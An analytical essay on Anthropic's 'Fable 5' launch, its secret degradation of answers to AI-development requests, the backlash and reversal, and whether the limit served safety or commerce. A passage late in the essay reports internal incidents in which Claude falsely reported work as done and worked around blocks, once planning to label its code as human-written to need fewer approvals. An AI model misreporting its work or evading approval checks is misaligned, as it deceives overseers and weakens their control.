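Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but adds filters that screen each request. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the filters would reroute requests on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

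### A limit that users could not see

Readers of Anthropic's 319-page system card soon discovered that the company treated requests for help with building frontier AI models differently. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which covered work such as building the software for a model's main stage of training, spreading that training across many chips, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at such work without telling the user, and wrote that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model."

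Anthropic named three ways it could give users a deliberately weakened answer. It could alter the user's request before the model read it, apply a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small number of the model's parameters.

In a passage that Willison (2026) highlighted, Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limit could affect a much larger share of those organisations' own requests. If they sent as many requests as the average customer, the share would be about three in ten (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send many more requests than most customers, so the real share was likely smaller, though still above 0.03%.

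Anthropic said it imposed the limits because it worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would be effective against those most willing to break the terms.

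### What the critics objected to

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from both open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

Many objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and wrote the Interconnects article, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether Fable 5 had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics worried about the effect on people who benchmark models or do AI research in the public interest.

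Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter, as it had for cybersecurity and biology. He found those filters frustrating but consistent. Because Anthropic treated AI research differently, he thought it had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".

Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, wrote that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who had written about GPT-2 in 2019, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal.

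Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would let down people who develop AI to fight cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The limit on AI development was probably too narrow to affect most of them, though the separate biology filter blocked a lot of drug research.

### The apology, and what Anthropic kept

Anthropic backed down the next evening. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologized. Anthropic would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as it already did for biology and cybersecurity requests. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 would instead get a refusal that gave the reason.

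Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. A visible filter therefore has to be more robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and rarely catches harmless work. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, so it chose an invisible filter.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this logic but thinks the choice was a serious mistake. He argues that once people know Anthropic may secretly weaken an answer, many who never trigger the limit will suspect they have whenever a reply about machine learning looks odd. He would prefer visible downgrades to secret ones, even in ten times as many cases. He graded the speed of the reversal A+ and the explanation B−.

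Anthropic kept the restriction itself, though Willison wanted the company to drop it entirely. *Behold Mythos!* compared it to Microsoft barring developers from using Windows to build applications that competed with Microsoft's own.

Anthropic later cited national security, which the original passage had not mentioned. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their own AI chips, for example. The company also cited its terms of service, which it described as standard in the industry. The national security reason may be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of motive because Anthropic gave it only after the criticism.

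Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and listed the changes, even the removal of the word "further". This was far more careful than most of the revisions Zhu studied. But the list omits the deletion of a reference to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", which was the closest Anthropic had come to explaining why the limit began with this model.

### What Anthropic had published beforehand

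No published rule would have let outsiders predict this restriction, although Anthropic had published some of what such a rule needs.

| Part of a trigger | What Anthropic had published before the release |
|---|---|
| Capability | A general concern about speeding up other developers |
| Test and score | None for limiting customers' AI research |
| Who decides, and by when | Nothing specific to this limit |
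| Who loses which access | Terms of service that bar customers from building competing models |
| Exit condition | None |

Anthropic had raised the concern in a risk report in February, so it did not invent it in June. The report also came before Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which it did just over a week before the launch.

Anthropic had also been working on the limit for some time. The revised system card describes early prototypes that made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning and show apparent distress. Anthropic then interviewed its models about the planned safeguards, and Mythos 5 raised several concerns. The company could have consulted its customers too. If it had published the plan a month before the launch, the outcry over secrecy would probably have come then, and Anthropic could have made the limit visible before anyone used the model.

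Publishing the rule in advance would have revealed less about Anthropic's motive. It could have shown that Anthropic wrote the rule before rivals asked Fable 5 for help, but Anthropic could still have written it with rivals in mind. Its terms of service, for example, were already public, and they forbid the same conduct for an openly commercial reason.

A rule against helping competitors nearly always benefits the company that writes it, so a principled developer and an opportunist would both willingly publish one early and enforce it every time. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the developer is principled should therefore still be at 50% after seeing the rule published and enforced, as in the worked example where opportunists restrict every model that meets the trigger.

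Saving computing power can't be the commercial motive for the limit, because it affects only 0.03% of requests. Protecting trade secrets is a more plausible motive. A comment on Mowshowitz's article suggests that Anthropic probably trained the model on internal documents, so the model might reveal the company's methods to a competitor.

### A model below the research threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, and the company stated in the system card that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic did not see AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the company's index of benchmarks, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Both models were about equally far above the earlier trend, which suggested that progress was not accelerating further.

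The company also examined 886 cases of its staff using a nearly final version for everyday tasks. In 41 of them Claude stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it wrongly reported work as done or verified. METR judged that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks.

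One reason to be cautious about Anthropic's conclusion is that the company withheld most of its internal measures of acceleration, citing competition. Another is that METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research by an earlier model.

Anthropic therefore considered Mythos 5 too weak at AI research to trigger the extra duties in its own policy, but strong enough to justify limiting customers. Mowshowitz noticed this tension and thought the account might be missing something.

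Both judgements can be right, because a model that cannot replace a leading research team may still help a less advanced developer build a training system it could not have built alone. Anthropic was similarly cautious in biology, where it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher weapons threshold but still added new filters. It had much less to gain commercially from those filters, so restricting a model below a threshold is not by itself a sign that Anthropic was targeting rivals. But if helping other developers becomes dangerous before a model can replace a leading research team, Anthropic could have published a separate, lower threshold for it.

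### Whether the limit binds Anthropic

If a rule always favours its author, readers can infer little about motive from its date, but they may learn more from its scope. Under the test of self-application, a developer that fears an activity should be willing to limit its own part in it.

Anthropic did not apply the limits to its own staff, who used Mythos 5 "extensively" for research and engineering before the release. In one case the model built the tools for an experiment on steering AI models, ran the experiment and reported the results. Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, though well short of doubling its pace. This exemption matters if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, because Anthropic is one of the developers best able to increase it.

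Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the lab with the top-ranked model could not use it for frontier AI work but everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But the second-best lab could use the top model to build a better one, so his rule might not slow AI development, though it would narrow the leader's advantage.

Anthropic's best reply is that it was particularly worried about developers with weaker safeguards. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses can refuse to send samples to a laboratory without proper containment, without being expected to destroy its own. Anthropic could add that if it gave up its own use, it would lose its lead while other companies carried on.

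This reply depends on Anthropic's safeguards being as good as it thinks. In 9 of the 886 uses, Claude worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of these, it planned to label its code as a human's work so that the code would need one approval instead of two. A permission check stopped it, which is some evidence that the safeguards work. But in September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because of incidents during its cybersecurity tests.

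Failing this test means that Anthropic gave up little by imposing the restriction, so the restriction is not strong evidence that the company is concerned about the pace of AI. Anthropic could have given stronger evidence by capping its own use of the model for AI research, or by letting an outside body compare its safeguards with those of its rivals. Failing the test does not prove that Anthropic acted for commercial reasons.

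### Whether the limit covers everyone who poses the risk

An even-handed restriction applies to everyone who poses the stated risk and to no one else. The table compares the limit with the two risks Anthropic described in the system card.

| Who is doing the AI development | Speeds up AI development? | Has weaker safeguards than Anthropic? | Does the filter apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
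| A careful competitor | Yes | No | Yes |
| A careless competitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A university or nonprofit lab | Perhaps slightly | Varies | Yes, if the request resembles frontier work |
| A partner with access to Mythos 5 | If it builds advanced models | Varies | No |

Neither risk matches the last column. The final row reflects a technical difference, since Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's filters, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners in April included the AI developers Google and Microsoft. Anthropic can defend this exception because it knows who its partners are and can hold them to a contract.

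The national security reason does not match the filter's scope either, because the filter can also block requests from an American university, which poses no obvious threat to America's lead in chips.

The best defence of the broad filter is that it can screen the content of a request but cannot reliably identify the sender. A foreign developer can open an account under a false name, and Mowshowitz considers terms of service and account bans almost useless against such developers. If Anthropic exempted everyone who claimed to be careful, careless developers would make the same claim.

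Anthropic can check who people are, and does so in other fields. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* promises vetted biologists a route to the model's full abilities. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* mentions plans to open access for biology and cyberdefence research, but none for AI development. A careful competitor or university lab therefore has no announced way to qualify.

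Anthropic could answer that even a careful competitor would speed up the race, but that conflicts with its defence of its own use. If the danger is speed, Anthropic can refuse all outsiders, but its own research is dangerous too. It can exempt itself if the danger is weak safeguards, but then it should also give access to outsiders whose safeguards are strong. It could reconcile the two positions by arguing that no other developer has good enough safeguards, or that it cannot check other developers' safeguards with reasonable effort. It made neither argument when it explained the limit.

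A commercial motive explains the pattern more simply, because a company protecting its lead would exempt itself and refuse careful and careless rivals alike. The safety concern may still have been real. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably acted on both motives, and that a company may legitimately refuse to help its competitors. But outsiders have little reason to believe that Anthropic would have imposed this limit if it brought no commercial benefit.

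### How later models treat these requests

Anthropic kept the visible limit when it released Fable 5.1 in September. The help page describes a "narrow set" of blocked tasks, which now includes writing low-level code for "certain non-standard chips". This fits the concern about foreign chips. However, Anthropic does not say which chips it means, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limit also affects an American company designing its own.

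Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, covers filters on Fable 5 and 5.1 and on newer versions of the company's other models, including Opus 5.5. Anthropic sets the filters separately for each model, and the guide does not specify which models block AI development. Neither the guide nor the help page covers Fable 5.2.

The guide explains the cybersecurity and biology filters by the harm that a request could enable. For AI development, it refers to requests that could help someone build "competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and omits the safety reason Anthropic gave in June. A heading in the revised system card also calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". The guide's wording is not an admission of motive, since a technical guide might cite the contract that customers have accepted.

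Anthropic now charges for requests that this filter blocks, even if the customer receives no answer. It also charges for requests blocked by its biology filter, but not by its cybersecurity filter. Anthropic says that charging discourages people from probing the filters, and that it charges only where false alarms are rare. Harmless machine-learning work can still set off the filter, and the researcher then pays for the blocked request. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August, but neither the guide nor the help page gives a condition for ending the limit on AI development.
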